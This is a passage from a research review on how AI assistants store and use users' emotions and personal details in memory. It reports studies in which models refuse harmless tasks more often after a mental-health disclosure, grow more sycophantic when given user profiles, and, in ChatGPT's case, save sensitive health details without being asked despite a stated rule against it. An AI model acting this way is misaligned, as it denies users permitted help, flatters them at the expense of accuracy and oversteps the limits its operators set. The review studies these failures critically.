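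Fang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of profiles by retraining two small models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The better answer was correct and treated the profile as irrelevant. After training on about 500 pairs, Gemma-2-2B's score on the emotion test with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. Its gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users went from 5.5 points to −2.3, so it slightly favoured disadvantaged users. Qwen-3-1.7B's score rose from 59.1% to 60.3%, and its gap narrowed from 1.7 points to 0.4.

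However, both models became worse at following instructions. Gemma's score fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, and Qwen's from 60.9% to 58.8%. A model that has learned to ignore some of its context may also ignore things the user wants it to follow, though the experiment can't establish that this is the reason.

The paper has two large limitations as evidence about storing emotions. Its profiles describe people's social position and don't record their feelings. Most of the models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the scores aren't evidence of how current assistants behave. The experiment still shows that a profile can impair a model's judgement of emotions even when the profile is irrelevant and contains nothing false.

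### Different reasoning behind a plausible answer

A profile may also change how a model reaches an answer without making the answer look wrong. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from mostly the same Amazon team, measures this with 422 questions that have no single correct answer. Annotators judged that the answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. One question is how to suggest gently that a man with thinning hair should shave his head.

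The model writes out its reasoning in steps, and a second model labels each step by the kind of value it expresses. The four main kinds are social, practical, protective and personal. The researchers then compare the labels from a run without stored information, $v_1,\dots,v_n$, with those from a run that includes a fact about the user, $u_1,\dots,u_m$:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{\max(n,m)}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\mathbf{1}[v_i\neq u_j]$$

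Here $\pi$ is a way of lining up the two sequences without changing their order, and the sum counts the mismatches. If the reasoning goes "practical, protective, social" without the fact and "personal, protective, social" with it, one step in three differs, so the drift is 0.33.

A model's reasoning varies a little even when the same question is repeated, so the researchers first measured that variation as a baseline. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding an empty opening such as "Okay" raised drift in the reasoning by 11% over the baseline, which wasn't statistically significant. Facts such as the user's age, job or disability raised it by roughly 30% to 50%, and notes about major life events raised it by 78%. In Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, notes about life events raised it by 23%.

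In these experiments, the life-event notes come closest to recording a user's emotional circumstances. One describes a user whose spouse died eight months ago and who finds it hard to decide what to do with the spouse's belongings. Another describes someone who lost a marketing job eight months ago and is running low on savings.

The result doesn't show that storing such notes is harmful. Fang and colleagues included them to check that the measure responds to something that ought to matter. The notes are also several sentences long, while most of the other facts take one line, so length may explain part of the difference. The annotators checked that the questions were independent of traits such as gender and income, but a question that passes that check can still call for different reasoning when the person asking has just lost her husband.

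Drift measures how much the reasoning changed, but not whether it got worse. But the paper also reports that people rated answers as less helpful and more distracted when the model had irrelevant facts about the user. In one example, the added fact also made the model reverse its verdict sycophantically, flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Retraining again improved some results and worsened others. The best version of Qwen3-4B reduced drift from 0.242 to 0.204 and gave more helpful answers, but its score on a strict test of following instructions fell from 52.9% to 46.8%. With one method, human raters found Phi-4-mini's answers more helpful, but rated them free of distraction 15 percentage points less often. Evidently, an answer can seem more helpful because it mentions the user's circumstances, even when they are irrelevant to the question.

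### Using a memory where it doesn't belong

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a test of whether models leave a memory out when they should. In the paper's example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for music to help her sleep. A similarity search retrieves the stored preference because it and the request are both about music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

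In the simplest version, the model receives one request and one stored preference and has to decide whether the preference should dominate the answer, support it or play no part. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored this low even though their instructions included judging whether the memory applied.

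More memories made the task harder. Given between three and eight irrelevant preferences, people correctly rejected the whole set 75% of the time, while GPT-5 never did. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5's low score fits this conclusion, but the smallest model did worst in the simple version of the task, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

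Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, asks the model to consider why the user phrased the request as she did. For a request $q$, a store of memories $m$ and a possible intention $i$, it uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(i \mid q,m) \propto P(q \mid i,m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

The first factor is how likely she would be to use these words if she wanted a particular thing. Someone who wanted pounding drums at bedtime would probably have said so, so the fact that she didn't mention them is evidence that she didn't want them. The second factor is how likely she is to want that thing, given what the assistant knows about her.

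This method raised the share of correct judgements about individual memories from 55% to 83% on failures collected from a large commercial assistant. Models using it got every judgement right only 24% of the time on RPEval's sets of several preferences, compared with about 1% for the same models without it. The method therefore doesn't make it safe to give a model everything about a user.

RPEval tests preferences, and feelings may be harder for a model to leave out of its answers. A model that can't leave out a user's taste for drums may also struggle to leave out "User is emotionally fragile about work" when the user asks for help with a cover letter.

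### Notes about mental health and mood

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) comes closer to testing a stored emotional profile. The experiment gave models multi-step tasks to carry out with software tools. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films, and some added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The tasks stayed the same.

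On the harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5% with no biography, 50.7% with the biography and 44.6% with the added sentence. GPT-5.2 fell from 62.3% to 55.7% and then to 51.9%. GPT-5-mini stayed near 75% throughout. The models also refused harmless tasks more often after the disclosure.

One vague sentence about mental health may make an assistant less useful to the user. The evidence is fairly weak, since the effects of the disclosure were modest and some did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, more than half of the loss had already appeared with the bland biography, so stigma cannot explain all of it.

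*ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at the company ZifaCorp, varied mood more directly by adding a block of text with an emotion label and an intensity to an AI companion's context. The block had no detectable benefit on any of five measures when the model also had an organised memory of past conversations. When the model had the raw conversations instead, the block improved two of Claude's five scores but lowered Gemini's rating for emotional intelligence from 4.06 to 3.71 out of 5.

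The block described the companion's simulated mood rather than the user's, which limits its relevance here. In a separate test, the researchers compared three ways of tracking the user's mood. A system that kept a running estimate with a trend did better than one that used only the current message, winning 17 comparisons and losing 2. But it lost to a simple average of the last three observations by 20 to 12, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some recent emotional context seems to help, but this test gives no reason to build an elaborate model of the user's emotional state.

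None of these experiments makes the central comparison, which is to store the same event as a bare fact, in the user's own words, as an emotion label and as a lasting trait, and then compare the answers. They also don't vary the age of a stored feeling to find out when it stops helping. Both experiments would cost little to run.

### Agreement, persuasion and disclosure

Researchers have studied sycophancy more thoroughly than stored emotion. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers with no context to their answers with a memory profile of the user. With the profile, agreement sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

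The way an assistant makes its notes may contribute to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the earlier chats, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories, possibly because extraction removes doubt. "I sometimes wonder if I'm just bad at this job" may become "User believes she is bad at her job", which gives the model a firm belief to agree with. If so, keeping the user's words would help here too.

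*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. It tested 18 models on 200 cases where a stored belief might bias an answer (sycophancy) and 200 where a memory from one part of life might intrude on another. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy cases and 53% of the intrusion cases. Memories about education and formative experiences intruded on health questions in 61% of cases.

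The researchers used a search procedure to find the cases most likely to provoke failure, and counted a model as failing if any one of three answers was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. In the control tests, sycophancy fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, and intrusion fell by a factor of between 2 and 12 when they swapped in memories from other cases, which shows that the stored content was causing much of the sycophancy and intrusion.

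All three studies mainly concern beliefs and traits. A stored feeling could have a similar effect, for example if an assistant with the note "emotionally fragile about work" agrees too readily that the user shouldn't apply for a demanding job. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes the general failure as relying on an old belief or decision when the task calls for facts or newer information. An assistant can make this mistake without flattering the user, by treating a feeling recorded in November as still current in March.

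The evidence on persuasion is less direct. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, summarises three experiments in which models adapted their arguments to the reader. In one, on a Reddit debating forum, personalised AI messages were up to six times as persuasive as messages from humans, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of personal information from the effect of using an AI. In a randomised trial of debates, which isolated the effect of personal information better, people were more likely to agree with an opponent who had access to it. The models in these experiments used posts, demographics or personality traits, not an assistant's memory of its user.

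The closest experiment to a test of emotional dependence is about disclosure. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared support agents with and without memory, using simulated users. Agents with memory mentioned personal details from earlier sessions, the users confirmed them and revealed more, and the system saved those reactions for later sessions. Removing only these mentions from a reply took away most of its effect on what the user said next. A record of someone's feelings could grow in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that memory causes dependence, because telling an assistant more isn't the same as depending on it and simulated users can't become dependent.

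### A false label that never expires

In the experiments described so far, the stored information was mostly true, but an inferred emotion will often be wrong, even if the software that infers it is fairly accurate.

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. A user is distressed on 10% of days. A detector reads her messages each day and decides whether to apply the label "distressed". Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it labels 80% of the days when she is distressed. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the other days unlabelled. Over 100 days:

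- she is distressed on 10 days, and the detector labels 8 of them;
- she isn't distressed on 90 days, and the detector labels 9 of them anyway.

That makes 17 labels, of which 8 are right:

$$P(\text{distressed}\mid\text{label}) = \frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 47\%$$

More than half of the labels are wrong because she is fine so much more often than not that even a low error rate produces many mistakes.

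Suppose the assistant saves one of these labels in March as "User is distressed", without a date, and retrieves it in November. If the user's mood in March has no bearing on her mood in November, the entry has a 10% chance of being true when the model reads it, the same as on any other day. The label therefore provides no information about her current mood, although it appears important.

Distress can last or return, which makes the old label somewhat better than that. Say that someone who really was distressed on that day in March has a 30% chance of being distressed on a given day in November, and that someone who wasn't has a chance of about 8%. Then the entry is right about 18% of the time:

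$$0.47\times0.30 + 0.53\times0.08 \approx 0.18$$

Storing the date with the label would prevent this decline. "The detector labelled 3 March as distressed" is a poor guide to how the user feels in November, but it is still 47% likely to be right about 3 March. Without the date, the label reads as a description of how the user feels today, which is less likely to be right.

Labels also accumulate if the assistant never deletes them. With a 10% chance of a false label each day, a user who is never distressed has about a 96% chance of getting at least one within 30 days ($1-0.9^{30}$). This assumes that the detector's errors are independent. In practice, the detector might repeatedly misread the same person's dry humour, in which case fewer people would get false labels, but those people would get many.

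Counting labels can help, and this is the best argument for a profile over a single entry. The user in the example gets 17 labels in 100 days, while someone who is never distressed gets 10. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can work backwards from the count:

$$\frac{0.17-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.10$$

This recovers the true figure of 10% of days. But it requires both a long series of dated labels and error rates that hold for this user, and a phrase like "emotionally fragile" preserves neither.

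### When a true note goes out of date

A note can also be accurate when it is written and become misleading later. The bereavement note in the DriftLens experiment places the death "eight months ago". If an assistant saved that wording unchanged, the note would still say "eight months ago" two years later. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) uses profiles in which a person reports symptoms of depression or social anxiety, and one starts, "Recently, I've been feeling low and finding it hard to feel hopeful." These are the user's own words, but "recently" means little unless the record also shows when she said it.

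Letting a model correct an old profile is evidently more effective than telling it to be careful with one. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on misleading memories in areas that include mental health. Some of these memories took an experience that was true in one setting and left out the circumstances that limited it. Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 77% of the questions in the first round. Safety instructions reduced this to 49%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20%. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, the high failure rates are weak evidence about normal use, but the comparison of remedies is useful. An assistant could correct notes about feelings by asking the user whether a note still holds and saving the answer with a new date.

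### The harm an assistant can do by forgetting

An assistant with no stored memory can also cause harm. If it has no record that a user's husband has died, it may suggest a restaurant for their anniversary. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question about medication on Thursday, an assistant with no record of Monday's conversation will answer as it would for anyone.

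*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rated the safety of health and financial advice with and without taking the user's circumstances into account. With circumstances considered in the rating, Claude Sonnet 4's answers to highly vulnerable users scored 3 out of 7 ("somewhat unsafe") when the model wasn't told about those circumstances. Including up to five relevant facts in the prompt raised the score to almost 4, still about one point below the score given without considering the user's circumstances.

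*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) also treats missing information as a possible cause of harm. Its test profiles include the user's emotional state, along with disability, substance use and the setting of the request, on the grounds that the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

Strict filtering also removes helpful memories. In one experiment, PersistBench gave the model only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, intrusions from unrelated parts of life fell from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But the model also failed to use a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%, because the filter had removed nearly every memory. When a second model chose the memories instead, intrusions fell to 31% and failures to use a helpful memory rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed.

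Memory can improve the emotional quality of a companion's replies. In the ZifaCorp experiments, giving the model organised notes instead of the full conversations raised ratings of emotional intelligence by 11%. But with notes, Gemini became 10 percentage points worse at telling fiction from fact. According to the researchers, this is because a short note can leave out that a statement came from a story, so a user who writes a story about a grieving widow might be recorded as one.

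In the bereavement case, a dated fact such as "Her husband died on 3 May" is enough to rule out the anniversary dinner, without an emotion label or a description of her as fragile. In the crisis case, the assistant needs to know what she felt. Even a label that is wrong more than half the time may be worth acting on that day, since asking her how she is does little harm and missing a crisis could do a great deal. By November, the same label is much less likely to be true, and treating her as someone in crisis may mean refusing ordinary requests. A developer could therefore reasonably let a detector influence the current conversation but keep its guesses out of long-term memory, and store what she said about the crisis with the date and a time to ask again.

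## What deployed assistants have been found to store

Researchers invented the profiles in most of those experiments, so the results can't show what real assistants write about real people. Outsiders rarely see such records because the companies hold them. But EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company keeps about them, and some are willing to share it. Dash, Wu and colleagues used donated ChatGPT histories to audit 2,050 memory entries in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026).

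### How the researchers found the entries

The 80 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used it for at least 90 days. Of the 80, 58 were men and 53 were under 35. The largest group, 27 people, lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. (Some news reports give the authors' countries instead, which are Germany, India and the Netherlands.)

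ChatGPT saved memories through an internal tool called "bio". Whenever the tool changed the memory, the chat history recorded a fixed confirmation phrase. The researchers searched for that phrase to find the text ChatGPT had sent to the tool and the user message just before it. They found entries for 65 of the 80 participants, an average of about 32 each. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or roughly one entry for every 11 messages.

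The tool updates and deletes entries, so the count may include notes that were no longer stored when the participant downloaded the history. The count also covers only what ChatGPT saved during a conversation. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has had a background process that draws on past chats, and this search wouldn't detect its output.

### Entries that nobody asked for

Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget" to find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each entry. They found explicit requests for only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%), and these came from 25 participants. They say ChatGPT created the other 96% unilaterally.

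A word search misses some requests, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", which contains none of the words searched for. The trigger words listed in the paper are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people with entries wrote mostly in other languages. If the researchers didn't translate the list, they would have missed an Italian user's "ricordati" ("remember"). But even if they missed as many requests as they found, users would still not have requested 92% of the entries.

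Users could find out about entries they hadn't asked ChatGPT to save. When someone told it "I prefer work life balance", the app displayed a notice that it had updated its saved memory, along with the new entry and a link for managing memories. The user could object only after ChatGPT had saved the entry, and only if she read the notice.

OpenAI has described this feature inconsistently. In June 2026, its *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still defined saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". About one in 25 entries in the audit fits that definition. OpenAI's current help page is more accurate because its definition also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context.

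### Feelings among the entries

Dash and colleagues also counted the entries that described the user's mental states, using seven categories adapted from psychological research on how people work out what others think and feel. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark which categories each entry contained and to count only mental states that the entry named or clearly implied. A second pass removed labels that the wording didn't support.

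By this method, 52% of all entries described at least one mental state. The categories break down as follows, with shares that add up to more than 100% because one entry can fall into several:

| Category | Share of mental-state entries | Example of what an entry recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | The user wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
| Intentions | 16% | The user wants to work on self-regulation |
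| Emotions | 14% | The user has been feeling lonely at times |
| Beliefs | 11% | The user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice, partly because doctors are hard to reach |
| Knowledge | 7% | The user didn't know what a Gantt chart was |
| Perceptions | 7% | The user finds that marijuana helps them slow down |
| Figurative language | 2% | The user says their hair looks like a basket of bananas |

Emotions therefore appeared in about 7% of all entries (14% of 52%), or roughly 150 entries. This averages a little over two for each person who had any such entries.

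The paper calls the mental-state entries "psychological insights", a label that covers even a user not knowing what a Gantt chart is. Most of these entries record what someone wants or prefers, which OpenAI built the feature to track. The emotion category is also broad. GPT-4o's instructions listed excitement and fascination as examples alongside sadness and frustration, so the 7% could include an entry about a user's fascination with volcanoes. The share of entries that record distress must be smaller, though some distress may also appear under other headings, such as health.

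Two authors labelled a sample by hand to check the results. They agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time, on average across the categories. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy for a rare category. If emotions appear in 7% of entries, someone who never marked an entry as emotional would still be right about 93% of the time.

Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favours storing lasting information, such as goals, over passing states, such as moods. This fits OpenAI's stated policy, but the audit can't establish that ChatGPT has such a preference, because people may tell it what they want more often than how they feel. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers would have had to count how often users mentioned a feeling that ChatGPT didn't save.

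### "Lonely at times"

ChatGPT did store a passing state when it recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family", and was looking for more companionship. The note is careful in some ways. It keeps the qualification "at times", doesn't score the loneliness, and mentions the friends and family, without whom the user would seem more isolated.

But the entry doesn't indicate when the person felt this way, so a model that receives it a year later is likely to treat the loneliness as current. ChatGPT could easily have included the date, since the histories OpenAI supplies contain a creation time for each message.

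Another entry recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". This is close to "User is emotionally fragile about work", the invented example of an emotional profile. The user may have described herself in just those words, without ChatGPT inferring anything. But the entry contains no event or date, so a real assistant's memory does include lasting descriptions of how someone feels. The audit doesn't count these separately from passing moods.

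The entry about relying on ChatGPT's advice raises a different concern because it records a user's dependence on the assistant that will read it. The user had little money and limited access to doctors. A model could use this information to suggest a cheap clinic or take on even more of the doctor's role. The audit examined only what ChatGPT stored, not how it later used the entries, so it can't show which happened.

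### Health and other personal details

To identify personal details, the researchers gave GPT-4o the definitions in the EU's data protection law and asked it to label each entry. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, such as names or details of someone's economic or social identity. It labelled 7% as containing special-category data, such as information about health or religion, which the law gives extra protection.

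Health was the most common kind of special-category data, appearing in 61% of those entries, or about 4% of the total. One entry recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. Another listed a woman's weight, her excessive hunger, frequent urination and burning feet, and a high blood sugar test result.

The figures are higher when counted per person. Of the participants with memory entries, 91% had some personal data stored, 54% had special-category data and 35% had health information. So a heavy user of ChatGPT may have only a few sensitive notes among dozens of harmless ones.

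The labels for special-category data are less reliable than those for mental states. On a sample of 100 English entries, two authors agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average. With that much disagreement, the true share could be well above or below 7%.

According to OpenAI's help page, as the researchers saw it in January 2026, the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively unless the user explicitly asked. If the labels are right, about 140 entries contained special-category data. The researchers detected only 84 explicit requests to remember anything, so at least 50 or so of the sensitive entries were saved without a detected request.

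A leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions, which Dash and colleagues also cite, told the model not to save overly personal or short-lived details. It is unclear whether the entry about loneliness broke these rules. Loneliness isn't a diagnosis, so a rule about health doesn't clearly cover it, and a rule about short-lived details applies only if the model can tell that the loneliness won't last. Some entries may also be older than that version of the instructions.

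### How closely the entries matched what users had said

The paper's summary states that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. The figure actually comes from counting words. For each entry, the researchers calculated the share of its words that also appeared in the user's text, then averaged the results. They repeated this with four amounts of text, and also asked GPT-4o to judge how well each amount supported the entry, from 1 (unsupported) to 5 (directly stated):

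| Text compared with the entry | Average share of words found | GPT-4o's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | 47% | 3.40 |
| All the user's messages so far in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The user's full history, including earlier memories | 84% | 4.25 |

Shared words are weak evidence that a memory is accurate, since "I'm not lonely" contains almost every word needed for "User is lonely". The full history is also longer, so it is more likely to contain any given word by chance, and it includes entries that ChatGPT itself wrote. This probably explains why the share of matching words rose from 63% to 84% while the model's rating hardly changed.

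Given the full history, GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as stated or closely paraphrased by users, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two authors checked 50 entries, ten for each rating. They agreed with each other 99% of the time and with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

Taken at face value, the ratings mean that nearly three of an average user's 32 entries had little or no support. The true number could be lower, because some information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. For example, one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and GPT-4o rated the entry with the user's name as unsupported when given only that message. The number could also be higher, because GPT-4o treated earlier memories as evidence, so one wrong entry could make the next look well supported.

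The mistakes in the paper's examples are small and understandable. When a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but inferring feelings from a request is riskier. Someone who asks how to cope with loneliness might be lonely, asking on behalf of a brother, or writing an article.

Dash and colleagues don't report separate ratings for entries about emotions, so the audit can't show whether these were more or less accurate than the rest. The ratings also measure whether an entry matched what the user had said, not whether it was still true.

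### ChatGPT's memory since the audit

The people in the audit used ChatGPT more than most, came mainly from the United States and Europe, and were too few to represent its users in general. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI also began replacing the memory system they used, starting with paying users in the United States. In the new system, a background process builds memory from many conversations. According to OpenAI's announcement, the old saved memories "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. In the audit, however, most entries followed no detected instruction, which suggests that the cues were often weaker than that.

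Explicit requests probably matter even less in the new system, although users can switch back to the old list of saved memories where that option is available.

The audit also gives a rough idea of what an assistant might store if it considered every message. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and write an entry for every message, including those from which ChatGPT had stored nothing. With Qwen2.5-32B, the share of entries containing personal data rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share describing mental states rose from 52% to 55–59%. ChatGPT had therefore been slightly selective. However, the models learned from only five users' data, and OpenAI's process for selecting memories may be quite different.

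The new memory should handle dates better, but OpenAI's examples, such as the trip to Singapore, have a known end, unlike loneliness, which may pass without the user ever mentioning it. OpenAI tests whether the system recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, but the announcement doesn't mention testing whether the system drops a feeling the user has got over.

The change also makes ChatGPT harder to audit. In the old system, each entry was a separate sentence with a traceable cause. The new memory summary is a high-level view, and OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Users and researchers who read it may not see everything that ChatGPT can draw on.

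Dash and colleagues propose that users protect themselves by rewording their messages. Their software changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, GPT-4o rated nearly all the reworded versions less revealing, and two of the researchers judged that about nine in ten still produced a useful answer. This works when someone wants information, but it would be little use to the woman who cried in her car, who presumably wanted a reply about her own day.

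### What four companies say about their assistants

OpenAI isn't the only company whose published rules leave feelings out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers the Gemini assistant, and Meta's help page for Meta AI discuss sensitive information or topics but don't specify whether the assistant stores emotions. The same is true of Anthropic's help page for Claude. All four assistants can save or use details from conversations without a specific request, but they differ in other ways:

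| Company | Sensitive matters | What the user can see | How to remove a remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | A summary or a list of saved memories, and sources for some answers | Delete it from memory, and delete the chats and other sources that contain it |
| Anthropic | Not stored unless the user opts in | Every topic that Claude remembers | Delete the topic, and also the chat, which Claude may be able to search |
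| Google | Gemini may use them if the user has shared them | A summary, for eligible users | Delete every chat that contains it, and disconnect any app that does |
| Meta | Certain topics may require an explicit request | A list of saved details | Delete the saved detail |

The audit is a reason to read these rules as statements of what the companies intend. ChatGPT stored sensitive details while OpenAI had a rule against doing so without a request. OpenAI's current page has dropped that promise and warns that "sensitive information can appear in Memory", which is a weaker commitment but closer to what the audit found. Dash and colleagues studied only ChatGPT, so their results don't show how well the other three assistants follow their companies' rules.

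Anthropic has the most restrictive default. The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, the user sees a notice with an option to include such topics in future. If the user accepts, another notice appears each time Claude saves a sensitive item. Claude doesn't save these items on mobile apps too old to display the notice. Turning the setting off removes the sensitive items already in memory. Claude doesn't save some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

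How this applies to emotions depends on how broadly Claude interprets "health". Anthropic's example of a sensitive topic is a gluten allergy, which suggests a broad interpretation. Panic attacks would almost certainly count, but a bad week at work might not.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy protect users less. Deleting a conversation used to remove what Claude's memory had taken from it, but it no longer does since the redesign, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates to 25 August. On workplace accounts, memory is off by default and owners can't view an individual's memories directly, but administrators can export them. The export could include an employee's remark that she dreads coming to work.

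Google is more permissive, saying that when Gemini's memory is on, it "may use sensitive info that you provided in your chats" to personalise answers. In a January 2026 post, Google added that it tries to keep Gemini from making "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health. Gemini can therefore use a diagnosis that the user has mentioned, but is meant to avoid guessing one. Google could apply the same rule to emotions, letting Gemini use those that users report while trying to avoid inferring others. In the EU and the UK, Google relies on users' consent for this memory feature.

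Google also deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, though users can change this to three or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. Gemini stops using a chat to personalise answers once it is deleted, so a remark about a bad day, or an entry such as "has been feeling lonely at times", would presumably expire too, although 18 months is a long time to keep a record of a mood.

Until recently, it was hard for Gemini users to check what the assistant had stored about them. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, notes that Gemini stores data about people "whether you know it or not". A single page where users can read and edit this data began to appear only in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that the page is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, although it also worked on a free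 account elsewhere. The categories listed in Emirates 24|7's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) include relationships, work, travel and devices. Moods are not listed, but a note about a painful break-up could fit under relationships.

Meta AI saves details it recognises as relevant and displays a "Memory updated" notice, which the user can tap to read the whole list. The user may have to explicitly ask it to save details on some topics, but Meta doesn't name those topics on its help page, so it is unclear whether grief is one. Meta AI also shares its memory across a user's linked accounts and personalises replies using the user's age, gender and activity on Meta's other products. Deleting a saved detail doesn't stop this sharing or personalisation.

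### Not mentioning a feeling and deleting it

ChatGPT now has a control that particularly suits painful memories. A user can highlight something in the memory summary and, where the option is available, select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces how often ChatGPT mentions the information, but it does not delete the source. The research on recovery seemed to favour an assistant that keeps a note but waits for the user to raise the subject. This control only partly does that, since ChatGPT may still bring up the memory when the user does not want it to.

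ChatGPT also now sometimes shows users the past chats, files or emails behind an answer, though the list of sources may be incomplete. When OpenAI introduced memory, its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* stated that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so a user who found "lonely at times" among her saved memories might not have known what she had said to prompt it.

Deleting a feeling completely takes more work. If the woman who left her job wants to delete her remark about crying in her car from ChatGPT, she has to remove it from the memory summary and any saved memory, then delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones. If she has connected a Gmail account that contains an email about it, she has to disconnect the account too. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. If she only turns memory off, her old chats remain, and ChatGPT may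 create new memories from them if she turns it on again. Even with memory off, OpenAI allows limited use of past context in "rare, high-risk situations", which presumably include a risk of suicide.

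## Field trials, interviews and cases from people who used such records

The audit showed that ChatGPT kept the sentence "has been feeling lonely at times", but not how the person it described felt when the assistant used it. To learn that, researchers have to study people who use such records for a while. Some did this years before today's assistants, with software that labelled people's feelings at work or showed them their old diary entries.

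### Labelling the hours of a working week

*AffectAura* (McDuff, Karlson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that gave every hour of an office day an emotional label. A webcam tracked the user's face, a motion sensor tracked her posture, a microphone picked up her speech, and a wristband measured changes in her skin that come with excitement. From these signals and the amount of activity on her computer, software classified her valence as negative, neutral or positive, and her arousal and engagement as low or high. She could then look back at a timeline with a coloured bubble for each hour, and point at a bubble to see that hour's emails, documents and meetings.

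The software inferred these emotion labels, and many were wrong. Across 110 ten-minute segments from five people, its labels matched their own ratings 68% of the time. Random guessing would match a third of the time for valence and half the time for the other two measures.

Six graduate students and researchers then used the system from Monday to Thursday of one week, noting the best and worst moments of each day. On Friday they first tried to remember the week unaided, and recalled only 55% of the 31 events they had noted. They were better at remembering how their dealings with particular people had felt. Of the 62 interactions they recalled, they rated 63% exactly as they had before on a seven-point scale, and only one rating was off by more than a point. Yet three of the six misremembered the overall tone of Tuesday, for example recalling a good day as a bad one. Six people are too few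 to establish much, but the results fit the larger experiments on recalled emotion, in which people were fairly accurate on average but still made mistakes about particular occasions.

When the participants looked at the timeline, the emotion labels alone seldom helped them remember anything. Names, emails and calendar entries did, and for four people, seeing when they had arrived at work or left was enough. Participants judged whether a label fitted only after working out what they had been doing. All six recalled at least one forgotten event in this way. Similarly, software in the EM-TRACE test almost never found the right event when it searched by emotion.

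The way the six participants judged the labels is more worrying. All of them found hours when the label contradicted their memory, but they usually noted the mismatch and moved on. When a label agreed with their memory, they often said so emphatically and explained why it was right. If nothing on the timeline accounted for a label, they tended to supply a reason themselves, such as a morning coffee or a bicycle ride to work. McDuff and colleagues warn that this could create false memories, and one participant wondered how much he was reading into the data. A user who finds "sadness, 0.8" next to 3 March may therefore attribute it to the rain that day instead of rejecting it, even if she had felt relieved.

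Four participants in the study by McDuff and colleagues favoured keeping records of unusual events. One wanted to remember an online chat with his father, because they rarely talked that way, but had little interest in a log of his dealings with his manager. McDuff and colleagues didn't measure well-being.

### Going back to one's own entries

Echo was a smartphone app in which people recorded everyday experiences and how they felt about them, and later returned to the entries to write reflections. *Echoes from the past* (Isaacs, Konrad and colleagues, 2013) reports three trials with 44 users, who together produced more than 12,000 recordings and reflections. Well-being improved on four psychological measures.

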